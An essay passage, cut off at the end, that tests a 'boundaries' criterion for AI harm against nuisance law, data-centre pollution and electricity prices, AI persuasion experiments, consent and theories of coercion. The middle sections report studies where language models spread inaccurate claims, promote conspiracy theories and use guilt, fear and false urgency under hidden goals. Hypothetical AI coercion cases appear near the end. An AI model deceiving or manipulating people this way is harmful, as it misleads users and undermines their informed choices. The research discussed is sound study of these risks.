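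When the victim is unusually sensitive, something crosses the boundary, but the direction of the crossing doesn't settle the case. In *Cooke v Forbes* (1867), fumes from a chemical works turned a neighbour's coconut matting black, but only because he bleached it with an unusual liquid containing tin. The judge said that a man may use any process he likes on his own property and that his neighbour may not pour in gas that spoils it. He still refused to order the works to stop, because the leaks were accidental and occasional, and left the matting maker to sue for damages. Nuisance law today mostly protects people of ordinary sensitivity, so the same gas can be a violation next to one factory but not next to another, and someone has to decide what counts as ordinary.

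### Smoke and competition

Suppose a baker sells 1,000 loaves a week at $4 each. If a rival opens across the road and the baker has to cut the price to $3.50 to keep the same customers, the baker loses $500 a week. If the rival instead burns damp wood and the baker has to spend $500 a week filtering the air, the loss is the same, but only the smoke crosses a boundary.

Economists have another reason to treat price effects and pollution differently. When the price falls, the customers save the $500 that the baker loses, so the change moves money from one person to others. The money spent on filters only restores clean air. Economists call the price effect a pecuniary externality and the pollution a technological one, and they usually recommend correcting only the technological kind. A right against price effects would also forbid nearly all trade, since anybody who buys a loaf makes bread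 very slightly more expensive for everyone else.

This reasoning assumes that people can trade or insure against whatever might happen to them. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when people cannot do this (when markets are incomplete), or when some traders know more than others, price changes generally do affect efficiency. For example, if a farmer has borrowed against her land and several neighbours sell theirs in a panic, land prices could fall so far that the bank calls in her loan because the land no longer covers it. She then loses a farm that was doing well, and if she could not have insured against this, other people's gains may not make up for her loss.

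Prices can also leave people without enough to live on. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the rice supply during the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed perhaps three million people, was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept up. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen allowed. If he was even partly right, ordinary purchases helped to starve people even though no one touched them or took their food. Under a boundary test, this is clearly not a crossing, so the case shows under-inclusion rather than indeterminacy.

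### AI data centres as neighbours

AI data centres have both kinds of effect on the people around them. The best-measured case of air pollution is in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of the Tennessee line, where gas turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared hourly satellite readings from April to July 2026 with those from the same days and hours in the two previous years. The amount of nitrogen dioxide in the air around the turbines was about 49% higher than its earlier average. About 116,100 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee.

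Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet's nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, a cost of $49 million by the usual method of valuing lives. Other models and assumptions give between 5 and 9 deaths a year. Half of the deaths occur within about 150 km of the site, and 82% occur outside Mississippi, which authorised the turbines.

A boundary test catches this effect, since exhaust goes from the turbines into people's lungs and nothing comes back, but the direction gets less clear with distance. The deaths come from fine particles that form in the air over several hours, typically when nitrogen oxides from the exhaust combine with ammonia, most of which comes from farms. Removing either the turbines or the farms would reduce the particles. This resembles the wall and the fires in *Bryant v Lefever*, except that here both parties send something across the victim's boundary,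 and the test offers no way to divide the blame between them.

Coase's comparison of costs is easier to make. Catalytic filters would prevent about 88% of the deaths. If they were fitted to new turbines and used for 30 years, they would avoid damage worth about one and a half times their cost, close to the ratio of 100 to 60 in the confectioner's case. Over a single year, the benefit is only 18% of the cost, and Mississippi authorises each turbine for a short stay. If Mississippi counted only deaths within the state, the filters would not be worth buying even over 30 years.

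If bargaining took no money or effort, the filters would be installed whether the company or the residents downwind held the right. But the residents live in many states and most don't know that the turbines affect them, so if the company holds the right, nobody will pay it to clean up. Giving the right to the residents would work better here. However, a strict right would forbid the turbines even with filters, because the filtered turbines would still cause about one death every two years.

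The turbines' effect on health also depends on the baseline. When Qiang and colleagues included sulphur dioxide and soot, their main model gave about the same health damage per unit of electricity for the turbines as for the regional grid, which still burns coal. The turbines kill several people a year if the alternative is no data centre, but they mainly change which people die if the same data centre would otherwise run on grid power.

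The effect of noise has a clearer direction, but the measurements are much poorer. Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*, found reported levels from 39 to more than 70 decibels, but no peer-reviewed measurements at any named American site. The usual decibel scale also gives little weight to low hums, which are what most residents complain about, so a site can meet a limit on that scale and still keep people awake. Quieter equipment helps. New fans at an Amazon site in Virginia cut the noise by about 10 decibels, at a cost the community put at $30 million.

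Residents of Southaven have sued over the turbines' noise. According to WCBI's *Class action lawsuit filed over xAI facility noise in Southaven*, they want damages and less noise but are not asking for the site to close. CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* reports that the mayor's advice to homeowners was "Consider selling." Coase would have counted moving away as a possible solution, but he would have asked what it cost. An owner who sells also has to accept whatever a buyer will pay for a house next to the noise, so the advice leaves the loss with the residents and in effect gives the plant the right to make noise.

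A data centre can harm other people's water with or without crossing a boundary. If it discharges polluted water into a stream, it crosses the boundaries of landowners downstream. If it pumps groundwater for cooling, it may dry up a neighbour's well without sending anything onto the neighbour's land, and in Texas the neighbour would usually have no claim.

Higher electricity bills cross no boundary. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves 13 states and Washington, DC, and holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. Its customers pay for those commitments. *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026), a New Jersey state report, shows the auction price rising from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 the next year and $325 in the latest auction, in July 2026. Utility Dive reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3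 billion of that auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centres, and $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the cost came from data centres that had not been built yet, so they raised their future neighbours' bills before they could make any noise.

The monitor gets such figures by working out what the auction would have cost without the data centres. But the price would also have been lower if the households had used less, so in Coase's sense all the buyers raise it together. Blaming the data centres makes sense if we treat the households' demand as the baseline because it came first, but coming first made no difference in the confectioner's case.

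Most households can't insure against these price increases or do without electricity, so the assumptions that make price effects harmless don't hold well here. An economist might say that most of the $6.3 billion is a transfer from customers to power plant owners, and that high prices will encourage people to build more plants. So far new plants haven't been built fast enough, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that the July auction was the third in a row that failed to secure enough supply.

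Joseph Bowring, who heads the monitoring firm, wants data centres to arrange their own generation or buy it in a separate auction. This would protect other customers from higher bills, but some companies would probably build gas turbines on site, as in Southaven, and their neighbours would breathe the exhaust. A company that wanted only to avoid crossing boundaries itself would stay on the grid and let the bills rise.

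## Information that changes beliefs, and consent obtained through it

Words enter people's minds through the senses and change what they believe, want and do, whereas rising electricity bills affect people without crossing that boundary. A boundary around a mind has to leave the senses open, because someone who let nothing in could never learn that the house was on fire. So a boundary test can't forbid every effect on people's beliefs, but if it forbids none of them, it allows an AI to do anything to people that it can do by talking.

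### Distraction, advertising and superstimuli

Dalrymple told a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that ordinary speech probably doesn't pierce a boundary, even if it distracts the listener. He makes exceptions for sounds that do damage and for sounds outside the conditions in which his abstract model of a person works. He puts certain superstimuli in the second group. A superstimulus is an artificial signal that gets a stronger response than anything in nature. For example, herring gull chicks peck harder at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a parent's head.

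The reader also asked about offering people a bad trade, knowing that they will accept it because of an advertisement they have just seen. Dalrymple thinks this is definitely not a violation if someone else showed them the advertisement, because the trader is only exploiting a tendency without having corrupted it. If the trader showed it, Dalrymple answers "maybe", because an unprecedented superstimulus would cross a boundary but an advertisement that works the way people typically influence each other would not. He was not happy with this answer, since he thinks ordinary advertising is already pretty bad, and he called the problem a weak point of the whole concept.

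His answers also leave a gap, because one AI system could run the advertisements while another made the trades. The trader would never cross a boundary, and the advertiser would cross one only if its advertisements worked in a way no earlier advertisements had.

Dalrymple suggested two fixes. The first is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all, with human-level AI supervisors rejecting any action they could interpret as a message. Another commenter replied that this was probably not an option, because companies and governments already use such systems to influence people. The second fix is a criterion for deception, which would at least let the systems communicate with humans.

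### Facts, falsehoods or pressure

Which rule would help depends on how AI changes minds. If it does so by giving people facts, it is using the open channel as most of us would want. If it does so by lying to people or frightening them, a rule could target those methods.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group. The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with checkable claims, but they also made more mistakes. When told to focus on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated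 that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

To test whether inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive, the researchers told one model to make things up. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

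Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against people with strong incentives to win, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then coached the debaters and, in one condition, limited the AI to human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%, which suggests that false claims also persuade.

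In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1, depending on its instructions. The ordinary version raised and lowered belief by about as much. In another experiment, the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments.

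*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of pressure, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. A second group talked to the same model with the same goal but without those instructions, and a third read information cards. In the political conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had been told to use them, and 8.8% when it had not.

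| Change to the AI | Effect on persuasion | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use facts and evidence | Rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Told to make up information | No significant change | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Held to human speed and length | Lead over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Told to promote a conspiracy theory with accurate arguments only | Fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points | Costello and colleagues |
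| Told to use manipulative tactics | No significant difference in most comparisons | Akbulut and colleagues |

Most of the effect on opinions seems to come from the number of claims. Hardly anyone can check 37 claims mid-conversation, so a false claim can persuade about as well as a true one. Requiring accuracy matters most when the conclusion is false, because the AI then has fewer arguments it can make. In about 15% of the accuracy-only conversations, GPT-4o did not argue for the conspiracy theory at all, often because it started listing true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Manipulative tactics added little. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, and disparaging other groups with larger ones. These correlations are exploratory and may not hold up.

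Getting people to act is different from changing their beliefs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, adding 16.2 points. Asking for small commitments before larger ones added 20.6, and combining the strategies added 23.7. Asking for commitments looks more like pressure than giving information does, but the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI may mostly have got them to do something they were already willing to do.

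The effects on opinions also fade. About ten months after the conversations with debaters and AI, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. This makes permanent damage to people's minds less of a worry, but the effects could still matter in an election held the day after a conversation.

### Four places to draw the line

Dalrymple draws the line at typical human interaction. This could rule out much of the AI's advantage, because no human debater writes 300 words in under a second. But it would allow the same falsehoods at human speed, as well as the methods of swindlers and cult recruiters, which people have long used. It might also forbid a tutor who explained calculus more clearly than anyone ever had. What counts as typical also changes over time, since people who have talked to chatbots for ten years will find instant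 300-word replies typical.

A rule against deception doesn't depend on what people are used to. Dalrymple pointed to a criterion by the writer Mariven, who argues in *What counts as a lie?* that deception is "misinformation on expectation". Alice deceives Bob if she expects her statement to increase his surprise at learning what she believes is true. One of Costello and colleagues' participants was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% confident after GPT-4o argued for it. His surprise at learning that the theory was false would have risen from about 1 bit to 6.6 bits. By this criterion, the AI deceived him if it treated the theory as false and expected this effect.

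The criterion doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it suits an AI that picks whatever words work. It also covers true statements that mislead, which matters because the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations in each of three experiments still raised belief by 5 to 12 points. A model can apparently follow such a rule. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it mostly argued against the theories.

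However, some deception is fair, such as bluffing in poker. A player who pretends to match a bet without putting in the full amount, hoping to see how the others react, also deceives them, but *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* treats this trick, known as angle shooting, as breaking their boundaries. Mariven's criterion can't separate it from the bluff, because the difference lies in what the players have agreed to. Truthful speech can also do great harm. Suppose an AI makes a recovering alcoholic's beliefs more accurate by telling him every evening which nearby bar has his favourite whisky at half price, and he starts drinking again.

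The whisky messages may be wrong because they get around his reason. Akbulut and colleagues use this criterion to distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. In their terms, rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons that people can examine, while manipulation deliberately circumvents or weakens their capacity to reason. But shouting "Duck!" to warn someone also gets around their reason, and people don't generally object to it.

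It is also hard to say whether making 37 claims in one conversation appeals to reason or gets around it. Each additional claim might add a little weight, as evidence should. More claims might also make it more likely that one suits the listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without thinking about the claims, which would get around reason. Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these explanations with their data, so even a very careful experiment has not shown whether the most effective known technique appeals to reason or gets around it.

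One could instead ask whether people would reject the influence on reflection. The alcoholic would probably object to the messages, and the person who ducked would not object to the shout. But people's reflections depend on what they have heard. Participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against them. After a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, they believed the theories less than they had at the start. They might have approved of the AI's influence after the first conversation and rejected it after the second.

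Very successful persuasion also changes the person who later reflects on it. A man who has spent twenty years in a cult may sincerely approve of how it recruited him. His earlier self would condemn the cult, but a racist who was proud of his racism might also have condemned the friend who patiently argued him out of it. Someone has to choose which version of the person to ask and what to tell him first, and those choices decide most of the hard cases.

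### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these lines. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, do not in themselves count as manipulation.

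Each condition removes some of the awkward cases. Shouting "Duck!" does no harm, and an honest tutor doesn't impair anybody's decisions. But the conditions also exclude a lot that we might expect a boundary around the mind to stop. If an AI persuades a man that aircraft are spraying him with chemicals, and he does nothing about it, it would be hard to point to a decision or a significant harm. The advertising passage resembles Dalrymple's appeal to typical interaction, and it protects the same practices he found pretty bad.

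The harm condition is also difficult to test before a system's release, because researchers must not seriously harm people in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count an attempt at manipulation as a harm in itself and measure how often the model makes one. But the number of attempts did not reliably predict how well they worked, so a developer could train a model to make fewer attempts without making it much less persuasive.

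### Who produced the consent?

People consent to many kinds of influence, and some pay hypnotists to help them stop smoking. On Critch's account of permission in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, crossing an agent's boundary is not a violation if the agent's own decision rule leads it to open that boundary, as with the two paramecia. Dalrymple's surgeon example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* shows how this could work for people. A surgeon tells a patient that he has a tumour and explains what the operation involves. The patient takes in this information through his senses, his decision rule leads him to sign a consent form, and the surgeon then cuts where the patient has agreed to be cut.

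Now suppose the lump is harmless, but the surgeon, who earns a fee for each operation, says it is cancer. The patient reasons as well as before, using the same decision rule, and signs. The lie reached him through his senses, so it doesn't count as infiltration under Critch's definition. If permission requires only following the patient's decision rule, the surgeon has permission.

Consent can't replace a line like the four above, even if we add the natural requirement that whatever produced the consent was itself either harmless or something the patient had agreed to. He did agree to hear the surgeon's opinion, but only because an advertisement called her the best in the city. We then have to check whether the advertisement met the requirement, and whether whatever made him believe it did too. Tracing this back eventually leads to his childhood, when nobody asked his permission for anything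 they taught him. The regress stops only if some influences are legitimate without consent, and saying which ones requires such a line.

A similar puzzle arises for cells. A commenter on Lakin's post observed that cells generally let viruses in, as they do nutrients, so the viruses don't break through the membrane. The commenter could not distinguish the two cases without referring to the cell's preferences. Critch can address the virus case because his definition of a living system requires decisions that preserve its ability to make decisions, and the virus goes on to destroy that ability. But a patient who recovers from a pointless operation can still make decisions as well as before, so this answer doesn't cover the patient's case.

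Courts stop the regress by deciding which false beliefs matter. In *R v Richardson* (1998), an English dentist had kept treating patients while suspended. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions for assault because the patients had known who she was and what she was doing. In *R v Tabassum* (2000), a man without medical qualifications had persuaded women to let him examine their breasts for a supposed cancer survey. The court upheld his conviction because the women had agreed to a medical examination, which this was not. In both cases the patients were wrong about the person's professional standing. A court could defend either result, but only by relying on more than the patients' agreement.

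Critch himself recommends the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics, as a guide to how a powerful non-human institution should treat people. It says that consent requires information, understanding and freedom from pressure. It also lets researchers withhold some information if the study needs it, the hidden risks are minimal and they explain everything afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues did something like this when they invited people to donate part of their pay to charities that did not exist, and told them so at the end. A review board supervised the study. Having an outsider judge the consent is a sensible way to stop the regress, but a board weighs risks against benefits, which a boundary test was supposed to make unnecessary.

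Warnings could help people know what they are agreeing to. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a warning before an AI tried to change their minds. In one experiment, another group also learned the AI's particular motives. If a warning makes people harder to persuade, some of the AI's effect on people who weren't warned depends on their not expecting persuasion. Agreeing to talk to a chatbot is then not quite the same as agreeing to let it try to change your mind. But a warning could also make people distrust true claims, so a drop in persuasion doesn't by itself show that their decisions improved.

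### Prediction without entry

An AI can also gain power over people just by learning about them. The post on poker retells an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. You are selling a used computer and hope for between $500 and $800, and a buyer is willing to pay between $400 and $600. Normally you might settle on $550. But if the buyer notices you look happy with the deal, he can work out that you would accept less and push the price down. If he gets it for $500, you have lost $50, although he has put nothing into your body, mind or house.

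Critch's exfiltration, meaning information leaking outward, does not cover this either, because it excludes whatever your actions reveal, including a smile. Most of what a company could use to predict you, such as your purchases, posts and movements, consists of actions or their traces. Exfiltration would therefore include a brain scan but not a system that reached the same conclusions from public data.

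The US Supreme Court faced a physical version of this problem in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents had pointed a thermal camera at a house and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The government argued that the camera recorded only heat that had already left the house. The Court ruled, five to four, that this was still a search, partly because the public did not generally use such cameras. That reason is weaker now that anyone can buy a thermal camera that plugs into a phone, and a rule based on typical interaction would weaken in the same way.

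Garrabrant, in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), describes keeping information inside a boundary as maintaining privacy, and keeping outside things from controlling the inside as maintaining free will. He notes that you can't draw an organism's boundary in the ordinary physical way if its environment is predicting it. When a company's server holds an accurate model of you, a copy of your decisions outside your body partly determines how the company treats you. Lakin goes further in his dialogue with Dalrymple, saying that if you could scan and simulate someone's brain in detail, that person would no longer be sovereign from your perspective, and the boundaries abstraction would fail.

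This seems too strong, because a woman who knows her husband will order the soup has not taken away his choice. He would lose much more independence if she could test a thousand remarks on a model of him and make only the one that got him to order the fish. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a modest version of this in 2025. They trained a model to predict which of at least 12 replies would change a person's mind the most, then sent that reply. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models and less than a point, on average, to that of commercial ones. Personal information about the listener never added more than a point. So prediction gives only a small advantage so far, though the researchers had only each person's demographic details and a short statement of opinion, not years of private messages.

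A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested a norm against speculating about what other people are thinking. For an AI, this norm would rule out much ordinary considerate behavior, such as guessing that a bereaved user doesn't want a joke. It would also conflict with the rule against deception, because Mariven's criterion requires a speaker to predict what the listener will believe after hearing a statement. An AI that refused to model people's minds could not tell whether it was deceiving them.

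Dalrymple suggested another approach, which he said he had not thought much about. An AI could use boundaries to identify the humans in its model of the world, and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them like characters in a video game. The AI could keep making predictions, but this would restrict how it used them. In Dennett's example, it might offer you $550 for the computer, as a buyer who couldn't read your face would. But buyers differ in how well they read faces, so someone would have to decide how well the AI should pretend to read them.

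## Threats and offers that cross no boundary

The buyer in Dennett's example can also push down the price of your computer without reading your face, by telling you what he will do if you refuse $500. If he says he will break your window, he is threatening to cross a boundary, but he isn't if he says he will stop sending customers to your repair shop, even though losing them might cost you far more than a new window.

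### Threats, offers and baselines

Nozick's 1969 account ties coercion to threats, so it needs a way to tell threats from offers. The same words can express either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick compares each proposal with a baseline. A threat makes the listener worse off than the baseline if they refuse, and an offer makes them better off than the baseline if they accept. Someone who refuses the robber is killed when they would otherwise have lived, while a patient who refuses to buy the drug is as ill as before.

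Nozick's baseline is the normal or expected course of events, which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He illustrated the difficulty with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what morality requires, and "threat" is surely the better description.

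When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever one the listener prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the moral baseline applies. In another of his cases, a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but one day demands an unpleasant errand as well. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is also a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the listener's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ. But if they always mattered, an employer who threatened to fire someone for never turning up would be coercing them, since most people would prefer to be paid without working.

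The boundary test handles the robber and the slave owner without any of this. Shooting or beating someone crosses the boundary of their skin without permission, however often it happens. In effect, the test gives everyone the same baseline, in which others stay outside their boundaries. But the dealer crosses no boundary by keeping his drugs, so under the test he coerces no one, although Nozick considered his proposal a threat.

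### Threats to do what one is free to do

Few people will worry about the addict's right to buy drugs at the usual price, but the same gap appears in ordinary business. Suppose a bank that may call in a newspaper's loan at any time threatens to do so unless the editor drops a story. Or suppose a company that hosts a charity's website threatens to end the service unless the charity endorses a political candidate. Neither business threatens to enter or take anyone's property, so neither threat is coercive under the boundary test.

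Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He thinks this threat is coercive, even though the donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just. Under the normal baseline, the threat counts as coercive because the donations would otherwise have continued. The cases of the bank and the hosting company also count as coercive under this baseline.

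However, the normal baseline counts too many proposals as coercive. When a butcher raises his prices, customers who refuse to pay are worse off than usual. Zimmerman, following Harry Frankfurt, argues that if they can get a better price elsewhere, the butcher's proposal is merely unattractive. To separate hard bargaining from coercion, we therefore need to know what else the listener could do, which the boundary test leaves out.

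The test fails most seriously on an employer's threats. Maximilian Kiener's article in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* contrasts "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" with "sleep with me or I will fire you". Both threaten dismissal. If the employer may dismiss staff at will, firing someone crosses no boundary, so the test has to treat the two threats alike.

The boundary test can't condemn the employer by treating the sex as a violation of the worker's body, because that would require the worker's permission to be invalid. Coerced permission normally doesn't count, which is why a robber can't claim that his victim gave him the wallet. But under the test, a threat is coercive only if it is a threat to cross a boundary, and firing someone doesn't cross one. The worker's permission is therefore valid under the test, and the employer has violated no boundary. So the gap in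 the test's treatment of threats also weakens its protection of people's bodies, which was its strongest part.

One could close this gap by giving workers a right not to lose their jobs for refusing sex, as many countries do, and counting that right as part of their boundary. This is a good rule, but legislators adopted it because they had already judged such threats to be wrong, so we can't use the boundary to explain why the threats are wrong.

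Some threats concern only the speaker's own body. A man who tells his partner he will kill himself if she leaves is not threatening to cross her boundary or anyone else's. Stephen White argues that the threat is wrong because it makes her responsible for preventing his act, when that responsibility shouldn't be hers. The same explanation may apply to threats to reveal a secret that one is free to reveal. It requires a view about which responsibilities people should have to bear, but it at least explains what is wrong with the threat itself and not only with the threatened act.

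### Offers that are hard to refuse

In Joel Feinberg's best-known example, a lecherous millionaire offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she will have sex with him. He did not make the child ill, and without him the child would die, so his proposal adds to her options without removing any. Feinberg still considers it coercive, because she must either comply or suffer something unacceptable.

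On his account, coercion depends on how much pressure the person choosing is under, whoever caused it. This fits the mother's situation well but has some strange results. A sufficiently tempting offer of money could be coercive, and so could a threat to pat someone on the back, if they were terrified of it.

Zimmerman looks instead at how the listener came to be in a weak position. He imagines that a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach, and the next day offers him a bad job as the alternative to starving. The owner of the island's only other factory, which is just as bad, had nothing to do with the kidnapping but makes the man the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man, but only the kidnapper coerces him. On this view, an offer is coercive if the listener would much rather have started from some other feasible situation and the person making the offer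 actively prevents that. The kidnapper's offer meets this condition because the man could be working on the mainland if he hadn't been kidnapped.

The boundary test can give a similar result, since the kidnapping was a crossing even if the job offer wasn't. But Zimmerman is inclined to call it coercion when someone quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges an infected man an outrageous price. If an accident had destroyed everyone else's penicillin, he would call charging the same price exploitation instead, because the seller would not have caused the shortage. There is no crossing under the boundary test in either case, since everyone who sold the penicillin did so willingly.

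The AI system that bought the dry region's only water supply is much like the penicillin buyer. On Zimmerman's account, "work for me or go thirsty" is coercive if the inhabitants would have had water on better terms without the purchase. This result is more believable than the boundary test's, but it requires deciding what counts as preventing someone from having something, and Zimmerman offers his judgement about the penicillin only tentatively.

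Zimmerman's account deliberately avoids any appeal to rights, which puts it at a disadvantage in one pair of cases. Suppose a man steals a car that a woman needs for her work, then offers to return it if she does an unpleasant job for him. His offer is clearly coercive. Suppose instead that she had stolen the car from him years earlier, and he takes it back and makes the same offer. Zimmerman is unsure whether this second offer is coercive. A boundary test easily distinguishes the two cases because it depends on who owns the car.

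Zimmerman accepts this uncertainty because he wants coercion to explain how people lose their freedom. The circularity objection applies here too, because if we had to decide whether capitalism respects everyone's rights before we could say whether employers coerce workers, we would have to settle the main dispute before considering coercion.

### The rights-based reply

Alan Wertheimer thought coercion does depend on rights. On his account, a proposal coerces someone only if it threatens to make them worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and leaves them no reasonable choice but to give in. The millionaire's proposal doesn't meet the first condition, assuming he has no duty to pay for the treatment, because he leaves the mother as she was if she refuses.

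*There are (STILL) no coercive offers* (Wertheimer and Miller, 2014) defends this view with the example of a patient who will die without an operation. She has "no choice" in much the same sense as the mother, but nobody thinks this makes her consent invalid. The surgeon isn't proposing to violate her rights if she refuses. Wertheimer and Miller had similarly argued in *Payment for research participation* (2008) that paying people to take part in research cannot coerce them, because offers of benefit are not coercive.

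The surgery example is a strong objection to Feinberg because the patient seems to be under as much pressure as the mother. It doesn't show that the millionaire behaves acceptably, since Wertheimer can still say that he exploits the mother and that doing so may be very wrong.

Defenders of the boundary test could use the same reply, but Wertheimer's rule covers more than theirs. Suppose a man is drowning, and a passer-by with a rope demands $10,000 to throw it to him. If the passer-by has a duty to rescue him, then leaving him to drown makes him worse off than he ought to be, so the demand is coercive under Wertheimer's rule. It isn't coercive under the boundary test, because withholding the rope crosses no boundary. Wertheimer can also distinguish the employer's two threats, since a worker may have a right not to be fired for refusing sex but no right to keep a job without doing the work.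 The boundary test gives the same results as his theory only if our sole duty to each other is not to cross boundaries.

Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, try to settle the dispute by distinguishing two concepts of coercion. The first makes an agreement invalid and usually involves a threat to violate someone's rights. The second is subjection to someone else's will, which can be bad for a person even when their consent is valid. The mother's case might involve only the second. This distinction helps describe the millionaire's offer, and defenders of the boundary test could accept it if they stopped claiming that the test covers everything we reasonably call coercion.

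### Power over other people

In *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, Lovett (2024) asks what is wrong with coercion rather than how to define it, and answers that it subjects one person to another's power. He measures this power by how far one person's attempts to influence another change what the other does. Power is smaller when those attempts are burdensome, and it is objectionable when it is lopsided.

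A mugger with a hidden gun has limited power over the people he passes, because drawing the gun could get him arrested or shot. Once he has drawn it, he has already taken those risks, so he can make his victim dance about as easily as he can make him hand over his wallet. This explains why the threat is wrong even if he never fires.

Lovett applies the same explanation to threats that involve no violence, such as an employer's demand for sex. In another case, the inventor of a cure will give it to a dying patient only if the patient beats up the inventor's rival. The patient would die without the inventor, so the proposal adds an option, but it also gives the inventor a great deal of control over what the patient does. Lovett's explanation seems to identify a feature that these cases share with a mugging and that the boundary test misses.

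Unequal power is not always wrong on this account. Students can accept a professor's power over them if they have decent alternatives, and nobody wrongs another person by having power they can't avoid having. But Lovett also gives weight to the consequences people face for using their power, which leads to an odd result. A king who can behead anyone without consequences also faces none for threatening his jester. Lovett accepts that the threat makes little or no moral difference, because the king already wrongs the jester by having so much power over him. By the same reasoning, if an employer could demand sex without risking legal trouble or even disapproval, the demand would add very little to the wrong, and it is hard to believe that the worker would agree.

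For AI systems, the king's case may be the more relevant one. An AI that could threaten people without losing anything might wrong them before it had threatened anyone. It could not avoid this by checking each of its actions, so somebody would have to limit its power. This is much closer to Miller's concern about gross imbalances of power than to a rule about crossing boundaries.

Not everyone who can withhold something important is a coercer in any serious sense. *Are Markets Coercive?* (Zwolinski 2026) points out that, on Hale's broad use of the word, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Zwolinski is willing to call this coercion in a purely descriptive sense, but argues that how much it matters depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls the other. A company town with one employer and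 starvation wages is therefore much worse than a labour market with many employers and unemployment insurance, although both restrict what workers can do.

The boundary test mostly reflects one of these considerations, directness. Its answers are therefore simpler than Zwolinski's, but it treats the company town and the competitive market alike as long as nobody uses or threatens force.

### What each side can fall back on

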